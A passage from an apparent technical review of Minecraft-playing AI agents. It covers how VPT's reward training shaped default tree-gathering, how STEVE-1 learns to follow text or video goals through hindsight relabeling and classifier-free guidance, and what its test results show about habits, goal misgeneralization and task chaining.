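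*GROOT* tested the same agent beyond the diamond task, on 30 short Minecraft tasks. Some of these start the player beside the sea with a boat, in a deep cave with an iron pickaxe, or on a plain with a stack of planks. The paper reports that wherever the agent started, it first looked for trees and prepared to mine diamonds, and that it had lost most of its ability to do anything that didn't lead to a diamond. It ranked below both the foundation model and the early-game clone. OpenAI's *Video Pre Training*, the documentation for the released code, also describes the cloned models as more general than the ones trained with reward.

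The remark about trees is an observation not backed by counts. VPT does not take instructions, so the agent could not be told what the tasks were, and its failure to row a boat was not a failure to follow instructions. But the behavior-cloned models had no instructions either, and they kept more of the variety of human play.

The training helps explain such a change. All 1.4 million episodes began in a new world with an empty inventory and rewarded the same items, so finding a tree was nearly always a good way to start, and the agent had no chance to learn when it would be a bad one. The KL penalty also weakened during training, so it did less to keep the agent doing the other things people do at the start of a game.

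VPT learned its habit of gathering logs from human data, not from reward. Both clones already had the habit, and the agent trained without human data never acquired it. Reward extended the sequence from wood to stone, iron and diamonds, and made the first step, gathering logs, nearly unconditional. The rewarded agent has a good reason to look for trees on the diamond task, but much less reason in a cave with an iron pickaxe already in hand. Its search for trees there looks like default gathering, stronger than the habit the clones learned from people.

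## From captions to STEVE-1: making a copied policy take instructions

VPT's policies had no input for instructions. In a side experiment, Baker and colleagues added one using the captions of web videos, and the resulting agent followed some sentences but ignored others. A year later, *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) retrained a VPT policy to follow short instructions given as text or video. Both agents learned to follow instructions by imitation, and the habits they had copied from human play competed with the instructions.

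### Captions as instructions

Many people talk while they record Minecraft videos, and sometimes they say what they are about to do. About 17,000 hours of VPT's web video came with closed captions. Baker and colleagues hoped that a policy trained to predict a player's actions from both the screen and the player's words would later do what a sentence described. Reinforcement learning with a number to indicate each task would have required them to choose the tasks in advance and write a reward for each, which is hard for a task like building a house.

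Baker and colleagues started from the smaller foundation model that they had also used for reinforcement learning, and cut the captioned videos into 30-second chunks. Every frame in a chunk got the same text, made up of all the captions in that chunk and the lines just before and after it. OpenAI's text-embedding service turned the text into 4,096 numbers. A small new network converted these into a signal, which they added to the policy's internal activations at every frame. They then continued behavioral cloning for four passes through the captioned video.

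Captions often work poorly as instructions because they are only loosely related to what the player is doing. A player may chop a tree while talking about something else, and a frame at the start of a chunk is also paired with words the player spoke half a minute later. Even an accurate caption may add little to what the frame already shows, since players who say they will chop a tree are often facing one.

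Baker and colleagues tested seven sentences, each in 1,000 games of five minutes.

| Sentence | What stood out |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to chop wood" | More oak logs |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | Many more wheat seeds, and somewhat more travel |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | A lot of dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | A lot of dirt |
| "I'm going to explore" | Much more travel |
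| "I'm going to find water" | Much more travel, and fewer logs |
| "I'm going to make a house" | No visible steps toward a house |

Some of the side effects have simple explanations. Seeds come from grass, which does not grow everywhere, so the agent sometimes had to travel to find it. Water has no trees in it. The sentences about wood and seeds also led the agent to collect slightly more dirt, probably because it uses the same attack movement for all three materials and can easily hit the ground when aiming at a tree or a tuft of grass.

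The effect on wood was modest. Ratios that Lifshitz and colleagues later published imply that the caption agent, when told to chop wood, collected only about 10% more logs than VPT's early-game clone did with no instruction, even though it had twice as long. The VPT paper counted only oak, the most common wood, so the true difference may be larger.

Other instructions failed outright. Baker and colleagues could not get the agent to gather flowers or hunt animals, which players do less often early in the game. In a separate test, they put the agent in front of a crafting window with various materials and told it what to make, but the instruction had no significant effect on what it made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one.

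Baker and colleagues attribute this to the fairly consistent order in which people gather materials and make tools early in the game. A player's materials already indicate what they will probably craft next. For example, someone with cobblestone has usually just mined it with a wooden pickaxe and has little reason to make another. The recordings would therefore contain few cases of players with cobblestone making a wooden pickaxe, whatever the captions said.

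The sentences worked best where players' habits left several actions open. A player in a new world might chop wood, dig, look for seeds or wander off, and the sentences could change how likely the agent was to do each. At the crafting window, players' habits mostly determined the next step, and the sentences made no clear difference.

### Short clips as goals

STEVE-1 describes goals with short pieces of video instead of captions. It does this using MineCLIP, a network that *MineDojo* (2022) introduced along with a large collection of Minecraft tasks and data. One part of MineCLIP takes in text, and another takes in 16 consecutive frames of video. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 short YouTube clips, each paired with what the narrator said at the time. Training made the two embeddings in a matching pair more similar and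 those in a mismatched pair less similar. A clip of someone digging up dirt should therefore have an embedding close to that of "get dirt" and far from that of "go swimming".

*MineDojo* used this closeness as a reward for reinforcement learning. Its agent got a higher reward when its latest 16 frames matched the instruction better. The agent did not transfer well to new instructions. It succeeded at hunting a pig in only 1.3% of attempts, and further training with reward raised this to 46%.

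STEVE-1 leaves the MineCLIP network unchanged and uses its embeddings to describe goals rather than to compute a reward. Each video embedding covers sixteen frames, or only 0.8 seconds, so the goal embedding for collecting wood might represent the moment when a block of trunk comes loose. Such a goal captures the end of an activity but little of what led up to it. For example, a clip of a player placing a crafting table does not show the player chopping down the tree for its wood.

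### Labeling recordings in hindsight

To learn to follow goals, the policy needs recordings that pair every action with a goal. Lifshitz and colleagues generated these goals automatically by hindsight relabeling, which treats something the player later reached as if it had been the goal from the start.

The technique comes from reinforcement learning. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate it with a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method replays each attempt with a goal that the agent did reach and recalculates the reward for that goal. In a puzzle where the agent had to set a row of switches to a target pattern, an ordinary learning method failed with more than 13 switches, while the same method with hindsight solved it with up to 50.

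Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the step of recalculating rewards. If an agent reached some state ten steps after an action, a policy can imitate that action as an example of how to reach the state in ten steps. Their agent began with no demonstrations, imitated its own relabeled attempts, and then used the improved policy to make new ones. They proved that this procedure optimizes a lower bound on the probability of reaching the requested goal. So imitation can partly replace reinforcement learning when the agent keeps collecting new experience.

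STEVE-1 applies the imitation step to a fixed set of recordings, mostly of people, and does not repeat it with new attempts of its own. The procedure, which Lifshitz and colleagues call packed hindsight relabeling, works as follows:

1. Take a stretch of play 640 steps long, or 32 seconds.
2. From the start, jump ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200, and mark that point. Repeat until the end of the stretch.
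3. At each mark, take the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames that end there.
4. Use that embedding as the goal for every step since the previous mark.

The average jump is about 107 steps, so a stretch contains about six goals. Suppose a player chops a log and then swims across a pond, and the marks fall at the end of each activity. The steps up to the first mark then have a clip of chopping as their goal, and the steps after it have a clip of swimming. Because the goal changes within a stretch, the policy also trains on examples of switching goals, which it would have to do if a user changed the instruction.

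The marks fall at random, though, so they can miss the end of an activity. If a player chops wood and then swims, and the only mark falls during the swim, the chopping is also labeled with swimming as its goal. Relabeling does not remove such detours, and Ghosh and colleagues note that their objective likewise gives no incentive to take the shortest path. STEVE-1's training data therefore includes a little chopping on the way to unrelated goals. But every goal lies at most ten seconds ahead, long enough to chop only a few logs, so this data could not teach the policy to spend minutes gathering wood before a swim.

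Relabeling also discards evidence of failure. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes this as the central limitation of imitating relabeled play, since the policy never learns that an action was a poor way to reach the original goal. If a player set out to build a house but spent ten seconds hitting a sheep, STEVE-1 would treat those ten seconds only as a good example of hitting a sheep.

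The ten-second limit also means that relabeling can miss a goal's prerequisites. Even experienced players usually need much longer than that to make a crafting table from nothing, and they will spend the last ten seconds mostly clicking in the crafting grid. Relabeling therefore pairs those clicks with the table as the goal, but rarely includes the earlier chopping. If STEVE-1 chops trees when someone asks for a table, it may be following a habit inherited from VPT or responding to trees in the background of the goal clip.

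Lifshitz and colleagues tried limits of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps and found that about 200 worked best. As the limit rose beyond that, the actions had less to do with the goal paired with them, and performance fell.

### A cloning loss with a goal added

The change to the network itself is small. VPT's policy first summarizes each frame as a list of numbers xₜ, then passes these summaries to a transformer, which relates them over time and predicts the next action. STEVE-1 adds the goal embedding z to each summary,

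xₜ → xₜ + Wz + b,

where training determines the weights W and b. The caption experiment had fed in its text at nearly the same place and in much the same way. The larger difference is in what the agents learned from. A caption may have nothing to do with what the player is doing, while STEVE-1's goals always show something the player went on to do within ten seconds.

The training penalty is the one for behavioral cloning with the goals added as an input:

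−log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ),

averaged over the relabeled recordings, where the z's are the goals so far.

This loss does not use reward. STEVE-1 does not play during this training, and nothing measures whether it could reach a goal. Reward can still affect it indirectly, because some of the recordings show VPT agents that were trained with reward. Lifshitz and colleagues estimate that STEVE-1's extra training took about 1% as much computation as VPT's original training and cost $60.

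### Turning a sentence into a goal

The policy takes goals in the form of video embeddings, so a user can give it a clip directly. A written instruction needs one more step. STEVE-1's solution follows the image generator DALL·E 2, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). One model in that system turns a caption into the embedding of a suitable image, and another turns the embedding into a picture. In STEVE-1, the Minecraft policy takes the place of the second model:

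p(behavior | text) = p(goal | text) × p(behavior | goal).

A small network, a conditional variational autoencoder, produces the goal. It combines MineCLIP's embedding of the sentence with random numbers and outputs an embedding like that of a matching clip. Because of the random numbers, the same sentence can produce slightly different goals each time. The STEVE-1 paper calls this network the prior, but it is separate from the habits the policy learned from people.

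The small network learned from 2,000 clips that people had labeled by hand, totaling less than half an hour of play, and 50,000 pairs that Lifshitz and colleagues found automatically. To find these pairs, they combined the 2,000 labels with 8,000 instructions written by GPT-3.5, and used MineCLIP to find the five clips closest to each. MineCLIP does most of the language interpretation. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the small network, STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, though it performed slightly worse across all the tasks they measured.

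Many of the automatically chosen clips showed a player hitting a block that had not broken yet. Early on, when STEVE-1 received such a clip, it followed the goal literally and avoided breaking blocks. This makes sense given the relabeling, which paired pictures of an unbroken block with the actions that left it unbroken. Lifshitz and colleagues fixed the problem by taking each embedding from eight steps later, when the block was more likely to have broken.

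### Guidance

Even with accurate goals, the policy often acted as it would have without the instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues addressed this with guidance, a technique that amplifies the instruction's effect on the policy's choices.

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained one network to generate images both with and without a label, such as a dog breed, by randomly deleting the label from some training examples. To generate an image, they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference the label made. The images then fit their labels better but were less varied.

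STEVE-1 applies the same idea to actions. During training, the policy has its goal removed 10% of the time, so it also learns to play without one. At play time it scores every possible action twice, once with the goal and once without, and combines the two scores:

guided score = (1 + λ) × (score with goal) − λ × (score without goal).

The guidance weight λ sets the strength of the effect. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the action's score. In CraftJarvis' *Source code for minestudio.models.steve_one.body*, part of an open-source toolkit that includes STEVE-1, the run without an instruction uses a goal of all zeros, and each of the two runs has its own memory.

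Suppose the policy has only two options, a habitual action and an instructed one, and the guidance weight is 6. The goal leaves the habitual action's score at 2.0 and raises the instructed action's score from 1.0 to 1.5.

| | Habitual action | Instructed action | Chance of the instructed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the goal | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| With the goal, no guidance | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
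| With the goal and guidance | 7 × 2.0 − 6 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 7 × 1.5 − 6 × 1.0 = 4.5 | 92% |

Without guidance, the instruction makes a difference, but the agent still usually takes the habitual action. Guidance raises the instructed action's chance from about 38% to about 92% without changing the network. It also lowers the score of any action that the goal makes less likely. If the goal had lowered the habitual action's score only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.8, guidance would have cut it to 0.6, and the instructed action's chance would have been 98%.

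In terms of probabilities, the guided policy chooses an action a in proportion to

p(a | o, z) × [p(a | o, z) / p(a | o)]^λ,

where o stands for the frames so far and z for the goal. By Bayes' rule, if the network's predictions are accurate, the ratio in brackets equals p(z | a, o) / p(z | o). In the relabeled recordings, this is how much more often the goal z followed when the player took action a than it did in that situation overall. Guidance therefore favors actions that are distinctive of a goal over those that players take whatever comes next. Ho and Salimans interpret their formula in a similar way, but warn that a judgment derived like this from a generative model is not guaranteed to be a good one.

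With the guidance weight tuned for each task, STEVE-1 collected 15 times more wood, 7.5 times more dirt and 23 times more seeds than without guidance, and traveled 1.7 times farther. For wood and dirt, the best weights were between about 5 and 7, and higher weights gave worse results. One likely reason is that guidance also amplifies the network's errors. At a weight of 6, if the network wrongly raises an action's score by 0.1 when it has the goal, guidance adds another 0.6. Lifshitz and colleagues used a weight of 6 for text and 7 for video in their main tests of STEVE-1's response to different instructions, while CraftJarvis' *Tutorial* for its version sets the default at 4.

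Lifshitz and colleagues compared the policy, which had also been trained to play without a goal, with a version that always had a goal during training. Without guidance, the version that always had a goal did slightly better on a few measures. But guidance requires a policy that can also play without a goal, and at a guidance weight of only 3, the guided policy collected two to three times as many items as the other version.

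### Why the instruction needed amplifying

Guidance cannot add anything the policy has not learned. If the goal did not change an action's score, guidance would not change it either. The 15-fold increase in wood therefore means the unguided policy already scored wood-gathering actions higher when asked for wood, but not by enough to overcome its usual behavior. Baker and colleagues did not use guidance with their caption agent, so it too may have learned more from the captions than its play showed.

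STEVE-1's goal training may have contributed to the problem. In the training data, the player always reached the goal within ten seconds, so when the goal was a log, a tree was usually close by. A user may ask for wood in an open field and leave the instruction unchanged for minutes. The training data has few examples of this situation, so the policy may fall back on what players usually do in a field.

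The need for guidance is good evidence that STEVE-1 has strong default behavior, but weaker evidence that the default is gathering wood. Lifshitz and colleagues describe VPT's default as running around and exploring, and guidance improved travel less than any other measure. If chopping trees were an equally strong default, a request for wood should need little amplification. The paper's published ratios also imply that STEVE-1 without guidance, even when asked for wood, collected only about a third as many logs as the early-game clone did with no instruction. This estimate is rough because it combines separate experiments, but it suggests that the unguided policy spent much of its time on other things.

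But log counts can exaggerate the difference, because chopping a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that keeps attacking with probability 0.95 at each step will finish only about 5% of the logs it starts, while one that keeps attacking with probability 0.99 will finish about 55%. A small change in persistence could therefore account for most of a 15-fold increase, even if the unguided agent already walked up to trees and hit them. Persistence can't explain everything, since seeds increased even more than wood, and they come from grass, which breaks in a single hit.

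Guidance also makes default gathering harder to detect. Suppose STEVE-1 has some tendency to chop trees whatever the instruction, and a user tells it to swim. If the goal doesn't change the score for chopping, guidance doesn't change it either, but it raises the scores for actions that lead to swimming, so chopping becomes less likely. If the goal lowers the score for chopping even slightly, guidance lowers it much further. With a guidance weight of 6 or 7, STEVE-1 could collect very little wood when told to swim, even though the underlying policy would often chop trees.

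## What STEVE-1 gathers under different instructions

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on eleven short tasks, only one of which involves collecting wood. The other ten show how often the agent chops trees when instructed to do something else. In two longer tests, they asked the agent for wooden planks and a tower, both of which require collecting materials first.

### Eleven tasks in ten worlds

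The short tasks are to dig, get dirt, look at the sky, break leaves, break wood, collect seeds, break a flower, explore, swim, go underwater and open the inventory. None needs a tool or involves stone. Lifshitz and colleagues ran ten episodes per instruction, each lasting 3,000 steps (2.5 minutes), once with text goals and once with video goals. They used the same ten worlds each time. To choose each video goal, they searched a tenth of their recordings for clips that matched a sentence, then picked by hand one that clearly showed the task.

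The STEVE-1 paper reports the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks, counted separately, that the agent held at any point. This undercounts what an agent gathers if it uses materials as it goes. An agent that chops three logs, turns them into planks and chops two more scores three instead of five.

Ten episodes is a small sample. An agent that chopped wood in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of going ten episodes without chopping any. Small differences between instructions therefore mean little, although some of the differences here are large.

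### When the instruction asks for the item

With a relevant text instruction, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as many logs as VPT did with no instruction, 22 times as many seeds and 75 times as much dirt. It also traveled 4.3 times as far. The VPT policy in this comparison was the early-game clone, which had already learned to collect wood more often than the foundation model but hardly ever picked up dirt. That probably explains why the gain was smallest for logs of the three items.

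A later experiment gives a similar ratio for wood. In *MineDreamer*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared STEVE-1 with the VPT agent trained with rewards to find diamonds, starting both in a forest. Their figures imply that STEVE-1 collected about 17 logs in 2.5 minutes when told to chop a tree, and that VPT collected about 3.5. This fits *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the same kind of VPT agent, which reports that it very consistently walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and goes on to crafting. STEVE-1 keeps chopping for as long as the instruction stands.

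The wording of an instruction also matters a great deal. Lifshitz and colleagues published the dirt counts for five text instructions, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Instruction | Dirt collected | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| Five phrases about dirt and digging, strung together | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

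Repeating the request in several ways nearly tripled the amount of dirt STEVE-1 gathered. With a similar string of phrases about trees, it gathered 1.6 times as much wood. A low count under a short instruction may therefore mean only that the goal embedding matched the task poorly.

### When it asks for something else

Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 collected less of an item under unrelated instructions than VPT did with no instruction. When told to break a flower, for example, STEVE-1 collected fewer logs than VPT. This is evidence against STEVE-1 gathering wood by default, which would keep its log count about the same whatever the instruction.

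The claim is less clear for dirt. The 75-fold gain implies VPT held about 0.36 dirt blocks if the comparison used the longest instruction, or about 0.12 if it used "get dirt". Both are below the 0.7 STEVE-1 held when told to break a flower, although the interval around 0.7 includes zero.

Lifshitz and colleagues also watched recordings of the video-goal episodes and noted which of the eleven things the agent did in each one, including things it had no instruction to do. They warn that these judgments are partly subjective. The table adds up their success rates, so the third column covers 100 episodes, ten under each of the other instructions.

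| What the agent did | When asked (of 10) | When asked for something else (of 100) | Instruction that most often led to it unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 10 | 20 | Get dirt, collect seeds (10 each) |
| Get dirt | 10 | 23 | Dig, collect seeds (9 each) |
| Look at the sky | 10 | 18 | Break leaves (8) |
| Break leaves | 7 | 19 | Break wood (9) |
| Break wood | 10 | 9 | Break leaves (4) |
| Collect seeds | 5 | 10 | Break a flower (3) |
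| Break a flower | 2 | 3 | Break wood, collect seeds, swim (1 each) |
| Explore | 10 | 20 | Swim (10) |
| Swim | 8 | 40 | Explore (9) |
| Go underwater | 4 | 11 | Swim (5) |
| Open the inventory | 10 | 27 | Look at the sky (10) |

Breaking wood was one of the rarest things STEVE-1 did without being told to. It broke wood in nine of the 100 episodes. Four of those were under the instruction to break leaves, which brings the agent to a tree anyway, and three were under "get dirt". It never broke wood when told to dig, look at the sky, break a flower, explore, swim or open the inventory.

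Those six instructions account for 60 episodes. If the agent had chopped wood in 5% of such episodes, the chance of seeing none in 60 would have been about 5%, assuming the episodes were independent. A lack of trees is unlikely to explain the result, because the agent broke wood in all ten episodes when asked to, and the worlds were apparently the same for every instruction.

By contrast, STEVE-1 swam unasked in 40 of the 100 episodes and opened its inventory unasked in 27. If it has a default behavior under these settings, it looks more like wandering and ending up in water than gathering. This fits the earlier description of VPT as usually running around and exploring.

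STEVE-1 may still have the habit of gathering wood. The uninstructed agent in the log comparison was VPT, and a cleaner test would run STEVE-1 itself with its goal removed, which its training allows. The video-goal episodes also used a guidance weight of 7, strong enough to hide any such habit in the underlying network.

### Leaves, dirt and the nearest animal

The same table shows many signs that STEVE-1 reuses skills. When asked for seeds, it dug in every episode and got dirt in nine, but collected seeds in only five. Like VPT's caption agent, it easily goes from swinging at grass to digging up the ground beneath it.

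Wood and leaves overlap in a similar way. STEVE-1 broke leaves in nine episodes when asked for wood and in seven when asked for leaves. Lifshitz and colleagues list this as one of their exceptions, but their summary, that STEVE-1 "breaks wood more than leaves", is easy to misread. When asked for leaves, it still broke leaves more often than wood, which it broke in four episodes. The difference of two episodes between the requests could easily be chance, and players often have to clear leaves to reach a trunk.

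Some of this reuse comes from the controls, since every block breaks under the same mouse button. The mistakes that Lifshitz and colleagues describe are better evidence, because they show which parts of a goal the agent tends to miss. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. They call this overgeneralizing and relate it to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

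Lifshitz and colleagues think this comes from MineCLIP's embeddings. Clips of someone hitting a cow and clips of someone hitting a pig probably have similar embeddings. The confusion can even help when no cow is nearby. *MineDreamer* reports a related problem with its own system, which generates pictures of the next goal for a policy like STEVE-1's. An early version drew dirt being broken while the agent was facing stone, and the agent tried to break the stone.

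The errors became less common with more training data. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked a version trained on less data to look up and punch a tree for a log, it often looked up and punched the air. A version trained on more data first walked to a nearby tree. So with more data the agent learned one preparatory step, though one short enough that it would often fit within the few seconds before a training goal.

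### More ways to ask for the same skill

Other researchers have changed only the goal that STEVE-1 receives, and found that it can do more than it did with the original instructions. Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024) used sounds as goals in *STEVE-Audio*. They trained one network to match Minecraft sounds with video, and another to turn a sound's embedding into the kind of video embedding that STEVE-1 already accepts. In two-minute episodes in ten worlds, the agent collected 1.8 times as much wood and 8 times as much dirt with a sound goal as with a text goal.

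Lenzen and colleagues also tested cobblestone, and the agent gathered only 0.7 times as much with the sound goal as with the text goal. Their ratios for wood imply that it gathered about 3.5 times as much with text goals as with video goals, although Lifshitz and colleagues had often found video better. Lenzen and colleagues did little to refine any of the goals, so the particular sentence, clip or sound probably matters more than the choice between text, video and audio.

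Sound prompts worked badly for tasks that involved placing blocks, since placing dirt sounds much like digging it. Some of these failures may have occurred because a user who plays the sound of dirt has not specified whether to place it or dig it.

In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) searched for better goals automatically. They ran the agent about a hundred times on a task and picked out its best and worst attempts. They then adjusted the goal embedding, but not the policy's weights, to make the actions in the best attempts more likely relative to those in the worst. This improved STEVE-1's results by an average of 81.6% across 17 tasks.

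Two tasks with very low starting points raise that average considerably. Success rose from 4.2% to 21.8% on one and from 1.3% to 6.2% on the other. The median gain was about 30%. These gains suggest that STEVE-1 has skills that ordinary instructions only partly bring out. On two other tasks, STEVE-1 never succeeded, either before or after the goal was tuned. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a policy with at least some ability at the task.

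### Planks and towers

Lifshitz and colleagues tested whether STEVE-1 would collect the necessary materials without further instructions when given only a final goal. They used video goals for two tasks, making wooden planks and building a tower, and the agent almost never succeeded. They then split each task in two, a technique called prompt chaining. For planks, the agent's goal was to break wood for the first 1,500 steps and to craft planks for the next 1,500. For the tower, its first goal was to get dirt.

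| Task | Final goal only | Gathering goal first |
|---|---|---|
| Craft wooden planks | Almost 0% | 70% |
| Build a tower | Almost 0% | 50% |

In the chained runs, STEVE-1 started collecting at once and kept going until the goal changed. It then quickly turned its logs into planks, or used up its dirt as it climbed. These runs show that it could carry out both halves of the task. The remaining failures probably came mostly from crafting and building, since the agent had broken wood and collected dirt in all ten episodes of the short tasks. VPT's house-building clone had a similar weakness, as it was much better at gathering materials than at putting them together.

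When given only the final goal, STEVE-1 evidently did not gather wood often enough, either from habit or as preparation, to make planks. Planks take just one log, and 2.5 minutes is plenty of time to get it. An agent that chopped trees regardless of its goal would often have had logs when asked for planks, and could then have crafted them.

A likely reason is that STEVE-1's training goals were at most 200 steps, or ten seconds, ahead. On average, the goal was only about 67 steps away, or 3.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to break one log by hand. In most training examples with planks as the goal, the player would therefore already have had the wood. Lifshitz and colleagues say the limit may be a bottleneck for longer tasks.

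Guidance may make the problem worse. It favors actions that are distinctive of the goal, but players chop trees before making almost anything, so chopping is weak evidence that planks in particular will come next. Guidance may therefore raise the probability of chopping only a little, or even lower it. Running the planks goal at several guidance weights would test this hypothesis.

*GROOT* reports that STEVE-1 with video goals did better than GROOT on crafting tasks, where a picture of the outcome contains most of the information the agent needs. Building was harder, which *GROOT* attributes to goals that show the outcome but not the steps. The failure described above is similar in that a picture of finished planks doesn't show the tree they came from.

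*MineDreamer* repeated both chains with text goals, running each 50 times and starting the agent in a suitable landscape. STEVE-1 completed them only occasionally. A tower had to be at least seven blocks high, which is demanding when the agent is instructed to build it only for the last 1,000 steps. The reward-trained VPT agent scored 0% on the chained tasks, which is odd for planks because that agent normally crafts them early on. The scoring for that task presumably required more than having planks, which might also explain some of STEVE-1's lower results, and the use of text goals may have contributed too. The 70% and 50% figures are best read as what STEVE-1 can do with well-chosen clips.

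### The tower made of logs

Lifshitz and colleagues found one exception to this pattern while studying the effect of more training data. After 60 million frames of training, STEVE-1 sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower, although its only goal was the tower. An earlier version of the paper said that the agent "learns to gather wooden logs and build a small tower", and the later version added "sometimes".

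Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the agent gathers wood before building a tower because the goal clip happened to show a tower of logs. The clip's embedding would then resemble those of clips showing wood as well as those showing building. An agent with that goal might approach trees because they look like the goal, and start placing logs once it had some. This explanation is simpler than prerequisite gathering because it doesn't require the agent to collect logs in order to build.

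The timing fits this account. STEVE-1's wood collection was roughly flat until 60 million frames and then rose quickly, so the log towers appeared around when the agent became good at collecting logs in general. But a planning agent would also have needed that skill, so the timing does not rule out preparation.

In the chained runs, however, the agent built with the dirt it was carrying, even though its goal was apparently the same clip of a log tower. Perhaps the logs in the clip influence what the agent does when its hands are empty, while the act of building matters more once it has blocks to place.

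Prompting the agent with a clip of a dirt tower would help to separate these explanations. If it still went to the trees, the picture of logs could not be the reason. If it dug up dirt instead, the material in the clip would seem to determine what it gathers, though it could be either preparing to build or just collecting what it saw.

### Who supplies the recipe

Lifshitz and colleagues list further tasks that STEVE-1 can do and what each requires. It needs logs to make planks, and planks to make a crafting table. To place the table, it must have one in the row of items at the bottom of the screen. It can craft a wooden pickaxe if it has the materials and is already looking at a placed table, and it can collect cobblestone if it already has a pickaxe.

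The list in effect follows the start of Minecraft's crafting order, because nearly every entry depends on an earlier one. To get cobblestone from an agent with nothing, a person would have to ask in turn for wood, planks, probably sticks, a crafting table and a pickaxe, changing the goal each time the agent was ready. STEVE-1's wood-gathering skill is useful for all of these projects, but in general a person has to know that they require wood.

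Lifshitz and colleagues propose giving that job to a planner, a language model that would produce the sequence of goals. But STEVE-1 can fail even with the right sequence. In *MineDreamer*'s third test, the researchers gave STEVE-1 a diamond pickaxe, told it to dig down and then, at the right depth, told it to mine horizontally for diamonds. It found none in 50 attempts. In the run they reconstructed in detail, it stayed level for a long time, then drifted downward and got stuck in bedrock, the unbreakable layer at the bottom of the world.

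## Where STEVE-1's gathering comes from

STEVE-1's wood gathering may come partly from reward training as well as from human players, although its goal training used no reward. Lifshitz and colleagues started from a VPT policy that may already have been trained with reward, and some of the play STEVE-1 then imitated came from reward-trained VPT agents.

### Four starting points

Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that most of STEVE-1's abilities came from VPT, because goal training added only about 1% to the computation. To test this, they trained four versions from different starting weights, each on 100 million frames. They then gave each version video goals and measured how far it traveled and how much dirt, wood and seeds it collected.

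| Starting weights | Earlier training | After goal training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Collects dirt fairly well, but cannot find and chop down trees |
| Foundation model | Imitation of web video | Chops trees |
| Early-game clone | The same, plus extra imitation of opening minutes | Chops trees |
| Reward-trained agent | Imitation of web video, then reward for items leading to a diamond pickaxe | Generally the best, with better chopping and crafting |

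The version that started from random weights still learned from people by imitating hundreds of hours of human recordings, but it lacked VPT's earlier training on web video. Dirt is usually right under the agent's feet, while to get a log, the agent must find a tree and keep attacking it.

In VPT's reinforcement learning run from random weights, which used rewards but no recordings, the agent also never learned to collect logs reliably. So neither a few hundred hours of recordings nor a reward for logs was enough to teach an untrained network to chop trees. STEVE-1 trained from random weights might have learned to do so with more training or with settings chosen for that starting point. Still, the result is good evidence that STEVE-1's tree chopping depends heavily on what VPT learned from web video.

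The version of STEVE-1 that started from the foundation model could chop trees, so reward-trained weights were not necessary for that, though they do seem to have helped. The reward-trained agent in this comparison had itself started from the foundation model, so the two starting points differ mainly in the reinforcement learning. Lifshitz and colleagues noticed improvements in chopping and crafting, which are both skills that earned points under VPT's reward.

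The STEVE-1 paper attributes the reinforcement-trained agent's advantage over the foundation model to the massive amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. That training also gave the agent a lot of practice in the game itself, whereas the foundation model had only seen web video, which looks somewhat different. Goal training should have reduced this difference, because it used recordings from the same game engine for every version. The reward therefore probably improved the skills themselves, although this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

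The result also bears on phantom crafting, the glitch that reportedly led the agent trained from the foundation model to make unusable tables. Lifshitz and colleagues found the released agent to be the best of the four starting points for crafting, which would be surprising if it had learned mainly to make such tables. Perhaps it never learned to make them, or imitating human crafting during goal training corrected the problem.

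All of this concerns what the agents could do on request. One could compare how much they chop by default by running the four versions with no goal and counting the logs they collect.

### Which weights the released agent used

In their paper, Lifshitz and colleagues do not specify which VPT weights the main STEVE-1 agent started from, only that the model was the "2x" size, with 248 million parameters. Baker and colleagues released five models of that size: the foundation model, the early-game clone and three reward-trained agents. The size therefore rules out the house-building clone, which they released only in a larger version, but leaves open whether the weights had been through reward training.

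According to *GROOT*, STEVE-1 started from the early-game clone. This is the most direct statement available, but it is second-hand, and the description it appears in mentions only contractor recordings as training data, leaving out the play generated by VPT agents. Elsewhere, the paper calls STEVE-1 a fine-tuned version of "the foundation VPT", though that may just be a loose name for VPT in general. Later documentation from the same team, CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, gives the starting point only as VPT.

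The comparison of starting points suggests instead that STEVE-1 began from the reward-trained weights. Lifshitz and colleagues found that these weights worked best, so they would have had a good reason to use them for the main agent, but they may have run the comparison after training it. They also used the early-game clone as the uninstructed baseline for STEVE-1. That would be natural if STEVE-1 had started from the clone, but the clone was a reasonable baseline in any case.

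The papers therefore don't settle which model STEVE-1 started from, and the training scripts that Lifshitz and colleagues released are the natural place to check. The starting model matters to where the gathering came from because the early-game clone's weights came only from imitating people, while the reward-trained agent had also gone through reinforcement learning in which it could earn points for logs in every episode.

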